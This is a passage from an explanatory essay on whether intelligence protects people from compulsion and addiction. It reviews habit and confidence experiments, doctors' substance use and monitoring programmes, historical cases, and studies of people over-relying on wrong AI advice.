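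Another reply is that an hour of training is far less practice than the thousands of cigarettes behind a smoking habit. The popcorn eaters and Webb and colleagues' smokers already had their habits when the studies began. Longer training may become easier to arrange, because people can do some versions of the avoidance task at home over the internet. *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion* (2025) reviews these versions, which use unpleasant sounds, such as screams, instead of shocks. At moderate volume, the sounds can be as unpleasant as the shocks. But de Wit and colleagues' version with a loud noise was one of the five failures, so changing the punishment won't be enough without much more practice or a better test.

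### When confidence and action come apart

In the shock experiments, researchers inferred what patients knew from what the experimenter had told them. In *Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence*, Vaghi, Luyckx and colleagues (2017) measured belief and action separately on every trial in 24 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 25 without it.

Participants moved a bucket around the edge of a circle to catch particles that flew out from the centre. The particles usually landed near the same place, with some scatter, but now and then that place changed. Before each particle appeared, participants positioned the bucket and rated how confident they were of catching it. After a miss, it makes sense to move the bucket a long way if the landing place has changed, but hardly at all if the miss was only scatter.

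The researchers measured each response with a simple ratio:

learning rate = distance the person moved the bucket ÷ distance by which it had missed

If a particle lands 20 degrees from the bucket and the person moves the bucket 4 degrees toward it, the learning rate is 0.2. A person who moves the bucket nearly all the way to each particle has a learning rate close to 1. Someone who has been catching particles for a while should be confident and have a low learning rate, because they have good evidence about where the next one will land.

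The patients' confidence rose and fell with the evidence much as other people's did. But they moved the bucket too much, reacting to small misses that they should have ignored given how confident they said they were. The gap between confidence and action was wider in patients with more severe symptoms. Vaghi and colleagues conclude that the patients understood the situation accurately but failed to use that understanding.

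This experiment is about as close as a laboratory has come to akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment. It is evidence against the idea that better understanding protects people, because the patients' understanding was already good enough. More intelligence might have made their confidence ratings even more accurate, but the experiment gives no reason to think it would have stopped them from moving the bucket.

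In a later study in 2020, Tricia Seow and Claire Gillan gave the same game to 437 people online. People with more compulsive symptoms again showed a weaker link between confidence and action, but they were also overconfident and worse at using evidence to adjust their confidence. If that is also true of patients, some of them may know less than the first study implied. Most of the online participants had no diagnosis, so both results could be right.

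### Rewards and punishments in cocaine dependence

In 2016, Karen Ersche and her colleagues ran similar tests on 72 people who were dependent on cocaine and 53 who were not. In one task, participants learned to respond to pictures to win points, and some of the points later became worthless. After long training, the cocaine users were more likely than the others to keep responding for the worthless points.

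In the second task, with the shocks and pedals, the cocaine users by contrast did not press the useless pedal out of habit. They were worse at avoiding the shocks while these were still real, and extra training didn't help. Ersche and colleagues argue that threats of punishment are therefore a poor way to change addicts' behaviour, and that it would be better to help them build new habits through reward.

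The difference between the tasks matters for what intelligence could do. Someone who keeps working for worthless points may know better and fail to act on it. Someone who doesn't avoid a shock may never have learned how, or may not care enough about it. Hogarth's objection also applies, since the cocaine users may have paid less attention during training. And the study tested people after years of drug use, so it can't show whether they had been like this before they started. (Monitoring programmes for doctors with addictions do rely on threats, backed by frequent testing.)

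### People who carry on after being told

Philip Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and his colleagues in Sydney have tried to separate people who don't know that an action is harming them from people who know and do it anyway. In their online game, participants click on two planets to earn points. Both planets are equally good sources of points, but clicking on one sometimes brings a pirate ship that steals points. The best strategy is to click only on the safe planet.

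Some people work this out and switch. Others dislike losing points just as much but don't connect the loss with what they clicked on. After several rounds, the researchers tell everyone which planet attracts the pirates. Many of those who had missed the connection then switch at once, so all they had lacked was the information. A third group keeps clicking on the harmful planet even after being told.

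In a 2025 study of 267 people from 24 countries, roughly a quarter worked out the connection for themselves and nearly half changed after they were told. The remaining quarter or so carried on as before. When the researchers retested some participants six months later, most behaved much as they had the first time, which makes it less likely that they were just having an off day.

An earlier experiment by the same group, from 2023, found that more people carried on when the punishment was rare, even if it was severe. This is worrying for drinking and smoking. A smoker can have a hundred thousand cigarettes without any of them causing noticeable harm, and that experience can make warnings less persuasive.

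Intelligence should help people in the first part of this game, where they have to spot which action causes the loss. It should help less once someone has told them, and adults who smoke today have all been told that smoking is harmful. The game may exaggerate how many people carry on after being told. Losing points to pirates matters much less than losing a job, so some participants may have carried on because they were bored or didn't believe what the researchers said.

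### What happens after controlling for IQ

Most of these experiments compared small groups and did not report whether brighter participants did better. A large online study from 2016 is an exception. In it, Gillan and her colleagues linked higher IQs to more planning and also measured compulsivity.

The main task is a game with two steps. In the first, participants choose between two options. One usually leads to place A and the other to place B, but about 30% of the time each leads to the opposite place. In the second, participants make another choice that may win them money. Suppose someone picks the option that usually leads to A, ends up in B by chance, and wins. A person who acts on habit repeats the first choice because a win followed it, while a planner switches to the other option because it is more likely to lead back to B.

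Gillan and her colleagues tested 548 people and then another 1,413. Participants also took a short reasoning test and, in the larger sample, answered questionnaires on the symptoms of nine kinds of problem, including obsessions, eating disorders, alcohol addiction and depression. The answers fell into three clusters. One, which the researchers called compulsive behaviour and intrusive thought, spanned several diagnoses and included answers to many of the questions about drinking and binge eating.

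People who scored higher on this cluster planned less, even after the researchers controlled for IQ, age and sex. Anxiety and depression showed no such link. Lower intelligence therefore doesn't fully explain weak planning in compulsive people, though Hogarth's review had given some reason to suspect that it did.

The effect was small, so many compulsive people planned well. It is also unclear which comes first, since years of compulsive behaviour could weaken planning. If poor planning does contribute to compulsion, intelligence helps, but only partly. A very intelligent person may plan better than most people but worse than others who are equally intelligent, and the second comparison may better predict whether they can stop.

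## Doctors and other well-informed people who become addicted

Medical schools select students largely for academic ability, then teach them what alcohol, tobacco and opioids do to the body. Even so, about 10–12% of American doctors develop a substance use disorder (involving alcohol or other drugs), according to *Five year outcomes in a cohort study of physicians* (McLellan, Skipper and colleagues, 2008). This suggests that ability and knowledge together are not enough to protect people. It is harder to find out whether doctors become addicted less often than other people.

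### Surveys of doctors' drinking

*Characterization of Problematic Alcohol Use Among Physicians* (Wilson, Tanuseputro and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 31 surveys covering 51,680 doctors in 17 countries. The share of doctors with a drinking problem ranged from about 4% to 35%, and response rates from 6.1% to 100%. The share depends heavily on the questionnaire used. In one Austrian survey, 13.4% of the doctors had a problem according to the full AUDIT questionnaire, but 34.9% did according to a short version that asks only how much and how often people drink.

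The largest survey, *The prevalence of substance use disorders in American physicians* (2015), used the short version. Of 27,276 doctors invited, 7,288 (26.7%) replied. Among them, 12.9% of the men and 21.4% of the women met the cut-off for alcohol abuse or dependence, which was 5 points for men and 4 for women. A woman who drinks one glass of wine on four evenings a week scores 4, so these figures must include many people without a serious problem. The lower cut-off may also be why a higher share of women met it. In a German survey that used the same cut-off for both sexes, 28% of male doctors and 7% of female doctors drank hazardously.

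A more recent Hungarian survey, *Prevalence and predictors of problematic alcohol use among Hungarian physicians* (Csabai, Simonyi and colleagues, 2026), used the full questionnaire. It found problem drinking in 8.9% of 1,374 people, who included some dentists and psychologists, and probable dependence in only 2. But just 17.2% of those invited completed the survey. If those who didn't were twice as likely to be problem drinkers, the rate among everyone invited would be about 16%.

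Doctors who drink too much may not think they do. In a Danish survey of 1,943 doctors, about three quarters of those whose drinking or drug use counted as risky called it unproblematic. Only 8% said they were overdoing it and meant to cut down soon. Some of the others may have been right, since the threshold for risky drinking was low. But any who were wrong had misjudged their own drinking or drug use despite their medical training.

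### Comparing doctors with other educated people

*Prevalence of Substance Use Among US Physicians* (Hughes, Brandenburg and colleagues, 1992) compared American doctors with other people of the same age and sex. Doctors were less likely to have smoked or used illegal drugs in the past year, but more likely to have used alcohol, mild opiates and tranquillisers. They took the prescription drugs mainly to treat themselves. The researchers thought the doctors' drinking might have more to do with their social class than with their profession.

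Comparing doctors with people of similar education is fairer. *Substance use disorder and alcohol consumption patterns among Dutch physicians* (Geuijen, Schellekens and colleagues, 2023) used national registers to compare 38,455 doctors with all 810,188 Dutch residents aged 25 to 65 who had a master's degree or doctorate, about 5% of whom were doctors themselves. The table combines the study's counts of diagnoses in mental health care between 2011 and 2016 with answers to health surveys.

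| Netherlands | Doctors | All highly educated people |
|---|---|---|
| Men with a diagnosed substance use disorder | 0.48% | 0.73% |
| Women with a diagnosed substance use disorder | 0.24% | 0.36% |
| Alcohol diagnoses per 10,000 people | 23 | 41 |
| Sedative diagnoses per 10,000 people | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Heavy drinkers among men who drink | 3.5% | 8.9% |
| Heavy drinkers among women who drink | 4.3% | 6.6% |

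Both male and female doctors were about a third less likely to have a diagnosis. Medical knowledge may have protected them, but they were also richer, with 76% of those surveyed in the top fifth of household incomes, compared with 55% of the larger group. The exception was sedatives, which doctors can prescribe, though this estimate is rough because only 22 doctors had a sedative diagnosis.

### Anaesthetists and easy access

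Anaesthetists know more about opioids than almost anyone else and handle them every day. *Substance Use Disorder Among Anesthesiology Residents, 1975–2009* (Warner, Berge and colleagues, 2013) examined the records of 44,612 American doctors who trained in anaesthesia and found evidence of a substance use disorder during training in 384 (0.86%). Where the records named the drug, 62% had used opioids, most often fentanyl. Few of the 384 had a known history of drug or alcohol problems, and the disorder typically began about two and a half years into training. Twenty-eight died from their drug use before they finished.

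*Substance Use Disorder in Physicians* followed 44,736 American anaesthetists after training. By the end of the study, 601 had developed a disorder and 114 of them had died of it. The estimated risk over a 30-year career was 1.6%. The study counted only cases that led to death or came to the attention of the certifying board, usually because a state had acted against the doctor's licence. This may be why the estimate is lower than the survey results.

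An earlier analysis cited in the same paper found that anaesthetists were almost three times as likely as specialists in internal medicine to die from drugs. Access to drugs is a better explanation than a difference in ability or knowledge, because both groups had got through medical school and anaesthetists, if anything, know more about the drugs. People who are drawn to drugs may also choose a specialty that uses them.

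Propofol, a common anaesthetic, shows the same pattern. *Fatal Administration of Propofol* lists 30 accidental deaths, 23 of them among medical workers who had been taking the drug regularly. It also describes a survey of 126 anaesthesia training programmes, all of which replied. They reported 25 people who had abused propofol in the previous ten years, seven of whom had died.

### Doctors who smoke

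Doctors know that smoking kills, but many still smoke. *Smoking Prevalence among Physicians* pooled 246 studies with 497,081 participants and found that 21% smoked. The rate was 24% among family doctors and 8% among paediatricians. Rates were higher in Europe and Asia than in Oceania, and they fell over time. *An international review of tobacco smoking in the medical profession* (Smith and Leggat, 2007) covered three decades of studies and found that smoking among doctors had declined steadily in most developed countries but remained high in some developing countries.

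By the end of that period, medical students everywhere could learn much the same facts about tobacco, so differences in knowledge can't explain much of the variation between countries. Local custom and price probably matter more. The decline suggests that knowledge helps, but in many of these countries the public was giving up smoking too.

### Stress, secrecy and the fear of losing a licence

Working in medicine may also add risks that offset some of the benefit of intelligence. In the large American survey, doctors with alcohol problems were more likely to be burnt out or depressed, and Csabai and colleagues found a similar link with burnout. But drinking can cause burnout as well as result from it. The American doctors who worked longer hours were slightly less likely to have an alcohol problem, which counts against overwork as a simple explanation.

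Doctors also have strong reasons to hide an addiction, since they can lose their licence for admitting it. Colleagues may keep quiet too. The certifying board had known about the drug use of only two of the 28 trainee anaesthetists who died.

Even doctors who seek help may do so in different places from other people. *Mental health and addiction health service use by physicians compared to non-physicians* (Myran, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) compared 41,814 doctors in Ontario with 12 million other residents. Before the pandemic, doctors saw psychiatrists almost four times as often as similar people did, but visited family doctors about mental health or addiction 38% less often. Their rate of emergency and hospital visits for these problems, before any adjustment, was about a seventh of other people's. Doctors would therefore look unusually troubled in a study of psychiatrists' records, but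 unusually healthy in a study of hospital records. The same problem could affect the Swedish registers, where men with high IQs had fewer diagnoses.

### Physician health programmes

In most American states, colleagues or regulators can refer an addicted doctor to a physician health programme. The programme assesses the doctor, arranges treatment elsewhere and then monitors them, typically for five years. The doctor signs a contract under which the programme takes no further action as long as they complete treatment and monitoring. Doctors who refuse or drop out risk losing their licence.

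McLellan and colleagues examined the records of 904 doctors who entered 16 of these programmes between 1995 and 2001. Half had a problem mainly with alcohol and about a third with opiates. A licensing board, hospital or other body had ordered 55% of them to enter, and relatives, colleagues or employers had pressured the rest.

Most doctors began with residential treatment, which lasted 72 days on average, and then had outpatient sessions for six to nine months. Nearly all the treatment followed the twelve steps of Alcoholics Anonymous and aimed at complete abstinence. Once back at work, the doctors had to phone the programme every working day to find out whether they had to give a urine sample that day. They gave a sample about four times a month at first and once or twice a month later. Staff watched them give about three quarters of the samples, and a typical test checked for 20 substances.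 Monitors also visited them at work without warning. After a positive test, most programmes increased the testing or treatment, and after a second one they almost always told the licensing board.

Of the 802 doctors whose outcomes were known, 79% were licensed and working five years later, 11% had lost their licence and 4% had died, including six by suicide. 521 (65%) stayed in the programme and never tested positive. The best-known result, that 81% never tested positive over an average of 94 tests each, excludes the 155 doctors who failed to complete the programme. Even the 65% figure is much better than the results of ordinary addiction treatment, after which 40–60% of patients relapse within six months, according to research that McLellan and colleagues cite.

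Even occasional drinking is hard to hide from this many tests. If each test can detect alcohol for one day, someone who drank on one random evening in thirty would have about a 96% chance of failing at least one of 94 tests. But a doctor who drank only on Friday nights might not be caught, because the tests took place on working days.

Later reviews report similar success. According to *A systematic review of the efficacy, effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of workplace-based interventions*, 14 other studies found abstinence rates of 56% to 86% among doctors. In their meta-analysis, *Success Rates of Monitoring for Healthcare Professionals with a Substance Use Disorder*, Geuijen and colleagues report that health professionals in monitoring programmes were about 1.5 times as likely to achieve long-term abstinence as the usual relapse rates would suggest.

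The results may not last once the testing stops. In Warner and colleagues' study of trainee anaesthetists, an estimated 23% of those whose drug was known relapsed within 5 years and 38% within 15. The records don't show how many of them had been through a monitoring programme. But relapse was as common among recent cases as among older ones, despite efforts to improve treatment.

### Is it the programme or the doctors?

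The doctors in McLellan and colleagues' study had misused alcohol or drugs for an average of five years before they entered a programme. Their intelligence presumably stayed about the same, so it can't explain the recoveries. Treatment, testing and the threat to their licence were new. Some would have recovered anyway, but probably not most, since on Heyman's figures only about 18% of alcoholics quit within five years.

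Doctors may still respond better to a monitoring programme than other people would, because they have a career to return to and can usually afford treatment that costs $5,000 to $40,000. Their addictions do not seem to be milder. *Lifetime psychiatric and substance use disorders* compared doctors referred to a programme with similar people who had sought treatment, and found that doctors who used alcohol, opiates or sedatives were more likely to have become addicted to them. But the doctors were less likely to have had major depression, which may have made recovery easier. To separate the effect of the programme from that of being a doctor, researchers would have to assign doctors to monitoring at random, or give other addicts the same monitoring and as much to lose.

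Ersche's experiments with cocaine users suggested that threats are a poor way to change addicts' behaviour. The programmes may still succeed because they make punishment likely and quick. In the Sydney game, rare punishments deterred fewer people. A doctor who drinks tonight could fail a test tomorrow, whereas liver disease, though severe, may come in twenty years or never.

After finishing their contracts, 67 of 515 doctors chose to continue being tested, usually to guard against relapse. This kind of precommitment takes foresight, which intelligence ought to help with. But the other 448 did not choose it, though some of them may have been confident, rightly or wrongly, that they no longer needed testing. Hardly anyone had entered a programme without pressure.

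Critics object that the programmes are coercive. J. Wesley Boyd and John Knight, who had both worked for the Massachusetts programme, argued in 2012 that doctors who disagree with an assessment have little choice but to comply. They also worried that some treatment centres have financial ties to the programmes that send them patients. In *Ethics and Management of Substance Use Disorders in Anesthesiology*, Fitzsimons treats the problem as balancing patients' safety against the autonomy of a doctor who is ill but still able to work. Some European programmes are voluntary, and the Dutch one has no formal links with the regulator.

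The American results also warrant caution. One of McLellan's co-authors worked for Alabama's programme, and the programmes' own staff collected the data, though under the researchers' supervision. The 16 programmes were the ones with good electronic records, so they may have been among the best run.

### Three case histories

Like Fieser's case, the three below are evidence that intelligence doesn't make people immune to addiction. They can't show how common addiction is among brilliant people, because biographers have little reason to mention a scientist who quit smoking easily. They are more useful for showing what went wrong and whether the person wanted to stop at all.

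William Halsted was the first head of surgery at Johns Hopkins Hospital. In 1884, while working in New York, he and his colleagues injected themselves with cocaine to test it as a local anaesthetic, and he became addicted. Doctors did not yet understand how addictive cocaine was, so his medical knowledge could not have warned him. But ignorance doesn't explain why he remained addicted for decades. After two stays in a mental hospital he was dependent on morphine, and he kept taking it while he developed new operations and trained a generation of surgeons. The main evidence is a private history by his colleague William Osler, sealed until 1969. Osler wrote that Halsted had been unable to get below three grains (about 200 milligrams) a day, but Osler thought he might have stopped by 1912. It is uncertain whether he ever stopped, or whether he sometimes went back to cocaine. His career shows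 that a person can plan and reason exceptionally well for years without overcoming an addiction.

Sigmund Freud, who was a doctor, smoked up to twenty cigars a day. In the 1890s his friend Wilhelm Fliess told him to stop because of his heart trouble. Freud tried, complained that he couldn't work without cigars, and went back to them. He developed cancer of the mouth in 1923 and had about thirty operations, but smoked for most of the sixteen years he had left. Max Schur, his last physician, describes this in *Freud: Living and Dying* (1972). In the 1890s Freud seems to have failed to do what he had decided to do. His later smoking is harder to interpret, because he believed that cigars helped him work and may have decided that they were worth the risk.

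The mathematician Paul Erdős took amphetamines almost every day for the last 25 years of his life. In 1979 his friend Ronald Graham bet him $500 that he couldn't stop for a month. Erdős won the bet, complained that he had got no work done and that mathematics had been set back a month, and started taking them again. The story comes from Paul Hoffman's *The Man Who Loved Only Numbers* (1998), which relies on what Erdős and his friends said. Nobody tested Erdős during the month. If the story is accurate, Erdős didn't think he should stop, so he is a poor example of someone who couldn't do what he thought best. The bet also doesn't show that he could have given up amphetamines for good, since he knew he could go back to them after a month.

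## Experiments on whether able people resist wrong AI advice

People may act on a wrong answer from an AI system because they don't notice that it is wrong, or they may know that they should check it and not do so. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot how much notice she must give a tenant, and it gives her the rule for a different country. If she sends a notice letter based on it because the answer looks fine to her, she has made a mistake. Her failure resembles akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement, only if she thinks "I ought to look this up" and sends the letter anyway.

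Most experiments count how often people accept wrong answers from AI, which researchers call over-reliance. They don't determine whether people failed to recognize that an answer was wrong or recognized it and accepted the answer anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, use a definition of appropriate reliance that covers both failures, since it requires people to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and then "act upon that discrimination". Of the 22 studies they reviewed, 20 tested novices, so there is much less evidence about experts.

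### Automation bias before chatbots

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, reports that autopilots failed to eliminate crashes partly because crews became complacent. It cites the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information. It also describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases.

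A later experiment tested whether experience helps. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
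|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced doctors were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to rate a mammogram correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but even they got more than half of these mammograms wrong. All the doctors had finished medical school, so the difference between the groups probably has more to do with practice than with intelligence.

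### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

The most direct evidence on intelligence comes from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They ran three experiments with seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is ten cents, but the correct answer is five.

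Some participants could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on the same screen as each problem. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on about half the problems and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, each time with a short explanation. Participants could ignore the model and typed in their own final answers.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot. Those with the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. Average confidence was 65% among people who worked alone and 77% among those with the chatbot. It was not significantly lower among those who had been given more wrong answers.

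In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per problem. They solved fewer problems than the others but were about as likely to follow wrong advice once they had asked for it (72% compared with 75%). In the third, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they had been right.

| Share of problems solved | No chatbot | Chatbot correct | Chatbot wrong |
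|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%. People who received them also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they weren't just distrusting all advice. But pay and feedback improved their unaided reasoning even more. Compared with having no chatbot, a wrong chatbot lowered their accuracy by 19 percentage points, versus 12 for people without pay or feedback. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which showed people that the chatbot was unreliable. Outside a laboratory, people rarely find out so quickly that an answer was wrong.

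Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with using a calculator, where the person hands over only one task and still does the reasoning.

The term makes the result sound worse than it was in one respect. People who worked alone got more than half of the problems wrong, presumably often with the same tempting answer that the chatbot gave. Someone who would have said ten cents anyway is no worse off for hearing it from a chatbot. In the first experiment, wrong advice reduced accuracy by about 14 percentage points. People followed the wrong advice on 80 of every 100 problems where they asked for advice. If it reduced accuracy only on those problems, they got about 27 fewer right per 100 than they would have without it.

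People with the chatbot also solved slightly more of the problems overall, about 51% compared with 46% for those without it, even though it was wrong half the time. If they had kept using it in the same way, they would have been better off without it only if it was wrong on more than about 64% of the problems.

### Resisting the answer or solving the problem

Participants also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence. Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments and a small extra sample (1,372 people in total), then looked at the problems where someone had consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer. People adopted the wrong answer 73% of the time, rejected it and solved the problem 20%, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong 7%.

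A person one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence had 0.37 times the odds of adopting the wrong answer rather than rejecting it and solving the problem. Excluding cases where people rejected the wrong answer but failed to solve the problem, average participants adopted it about 79% of the time, so the odds ratio implies roughly 58% for people one standard deviation above average. Need for cognition also seemed to protect people (odds ratio 0.46), while trust in AI had the opposite effect (4.36).

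The second experiment doesn't fit this so well, because fluid intelligence predicted neither how much people consulted the chatbot nor how often they followed its advice. However, the analysis of how often they followed it seems to have combined correct and wrong advice. If more intelligent people followed correct advice more often and wrong advice less often, the two effects could have cancelled out. The result for consulting is harder to explain this way. People who used the chatbot at least twice had almost the same average intelligence score as those who used it once or never (6.12 and 6.16 out of 13), although they enjoyed thinking slightly less and trusted AI more.

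A more serious limitation is that the odds ratio of 0.37 partly measures whether people can solve the problems. It compares adopting the wrong answer with rejecting it and then getting the right one, and people are unlikely to do the latter unless they can work out the right answer. Suppose Ann can solve 40 in 100 of the problems unaided and Beth can solve 60. Half the time, each accepts the chatbot's answer without thinking. The other half, each tries the problem herself and accepts the chatbot's answer only if she gets stuck. Ann then rejects 20 in 100 wrong answers and Beth rejects 30. Beth's odds of accepting a wrong answer are 0.58 times Ann's, even though she is no more likely to try the problem herself. If Ann could solve 30 in 100 and Beth 70, the ratio would be 0.33.

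So some of the apparent protection, possibly most of it, could come from being good at this kind of problem. That skill still helps people notice errors, but we can infer little from it about whether intelligent people are better at checking when they know they should. Need for cognition is not an ability, so its effect is more suggestive, but people who enjoy thinking may also have more practice with such problems.

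### Not knowing and not checking

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, which can't be worked out by reasoning. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the AI advice was almost always wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

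In one of the five experiments, people declined to answer 44% of the questions when they had no AI and 3% when they could ask for its advice. The result was similar when the advice appeared automatically, with people declining 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without it. In another experiment, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI advice, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

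Financial stakes helped only a little. One experiment reminded people before every question that they would gain 10 cents for a correct answer and lose 10 cents for a wrong one. They asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and declined to answer 8% of the questions instead of 2%, but people with the same stakes and no AI declined 41%. Remembering that they didn't know the answer would have protected them, but the advice seems to have made them forget it. They probably believed that the AI knew, so this looks like the first failure rather than the second.

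An experiment by Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, comes closer to the second. They asked 200 Americans to plan four events, including a camping trip and a staff retreat, and offered a $10 bonus for the most complete plan for each. Participants could ask to see an AI-written plan from which the researchers had removed one key step. An on-screen note warned that AI systems can make mistakes and suggested checking important information. Those who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but often missed the key step.

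However, participants who read the warning may not have agreed with it. Some may have thought the plan looked complete, and others may have decided that a small chance of $10 wasn't worth the effort of checking. Neither group would have acted against their own judgement. To detect akrasia, researchers would have to ask people beforehand which answers they think they should check, then record whether they check them. If they also measured intelligence, they could see whether more intelligent people are more likely to check the answers they think they should. Neither Shaw and Nave nor Colombatto and colleagues did this.

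### Tutors and quiz players

Comparing people who are equally good at a task without AI avoids the problem of Ann and Beth. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) made this comparison almost by accident in *AI Knows Best?*. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 laypeople to judge whether examples of praise for a student were effective, expecting the tutors to be the experts. Without AI, the tutors got 70% right and the laypeople 71%.

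Both groups then saw labels from GPT-4, 80% of which were correct by design. Tutors accepted 66% of the wrong labels and laypeople accepted 75%. But the tutors also rejected more of the correct labels (21% compared with 13%). Tutors scored 70% overall and laypeople 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The laypeople's lead was statistically significant with some of the explanations that the researchers added to the labels.

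The tutors were more sceptical than the laypeople, but hardly better at telling correct labels from wrong ones. They agreed with correct labels 13 percentage points more often than with wrong ones, compared with 11 points for the laypeople. At these rates, the AI would have to be wrong on more than about 43% of the examples for the tutors to judge more labels correctly than the laypeople. The tutors were also much younger on average (22 compared with 39), so their training may not explain their scepticism.

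Skilled quiz players did much better. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran two tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams, each with two AI teammates. For some questions, a team agreed on its own answer, then saw the two AI systems' answers and gave a final one. The teams got 43% right on their own and 82% after seeing the AI answers. Always picking the better of the two AI answers would have got them 78%.

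Expertise protected the players when they already knew the answer. When a team's own answer was right, it switched to a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time. This figure isn't comparable to the 73% in Shaw and Nave's experiments, because it counts only occasions when a team gave up a correct answer. On about half of the questions, the players had no answer or weren't confident of theirs, and then they took an AI answer 96% of the time. The AI was wrong in about a quarter of those cases.

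But when the two AI systems disagreed and one was right, teams learned to pick the right one, going from 27% of the time early on to 75% later. The players were motivated, saw how each system performed and could discuss its answers with their teammates. Teams that were better at quizzes were not better at using AI. Some strong teams ignored too much good advice and some weak ones accepted too much bad advice, but nine teams are too few to show a reliable pattern.

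When a team was wrong and one of its AI systems gave the same wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other system's correct answer 64.5% of the time. A knowledgeable person may treat a matching answer from an AI system as independent confirmation even when both have made the same obvious mistake.

### Doctors who had training in AI

The 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* included 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered how to critically evaluate output from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or other sources. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

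Doctors who received AI advice with errors in three of six cases scored 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who received error-free advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points on average. Looking at the advice was optional, and about 70% of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

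Twenty hours of training did not fully protect doctors from bad advice. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it, and untrained doctors might have done worse. The trial also had no group without advice, so part of the gap between the two groups comes from good advice helping the second group.

In a follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy on 72 doctors with AI training. Half of them saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, coloured according to the average rating from three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Like moving to a different room in the popcorn experiment, the traffic light changed the situation,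 not the person's ability. It showed doctors when to check, which may be what a capable person most needs. It works only if the other models don't make the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

### Experts who reject good advice

Experts seem more prone to the opposite error, rejecting correct advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed invented patients with or without a language model. Doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors may have distrusted its good answers, or they may not have known how to ask for them.

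Believing they are experts may be enough to make people resist AI advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make a series of personal finance decisions. People who rated their own financial skill highly switched to the AI's recommendation 38% of the time, compared with 73% for everyone else, although the recommendation was always good. When the AI had stayed silent on some earlier decisions, the rate rose to 53% among people who rated their skill highly and fell to 68% among the others. The researchers think that constantly comparing advice with their own opinion tires people who trust their own judgement.

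Not all of this resistance was a mistake. Each decision had two good options, and if someone had already picked one, the AI recommended the other, so keeping the original choice did no harm. The researchers also asked people to rate their own financial skill instead of testing it, and these ratings may be no better a guide than self-rated intelligence.

Rejecting wrong advice is therefore poor evidence of good judgement unless the person also accepts correct advice, since someone who ignored all AI advice would reject the wrong advice too. Shaw and Nave's third experiment is encouraging because pay and feedback made people better at both. With the tutors, one kind of error mostly fell while the other rose.

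### Knowing about AI and knowing how well one did

People decide whether to check AI advice partly by judging how well they are doing. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested that judgement by having 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about 3 points higher than people who had solved the problems without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points, according to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026). A second study with 452 people supported these findings.

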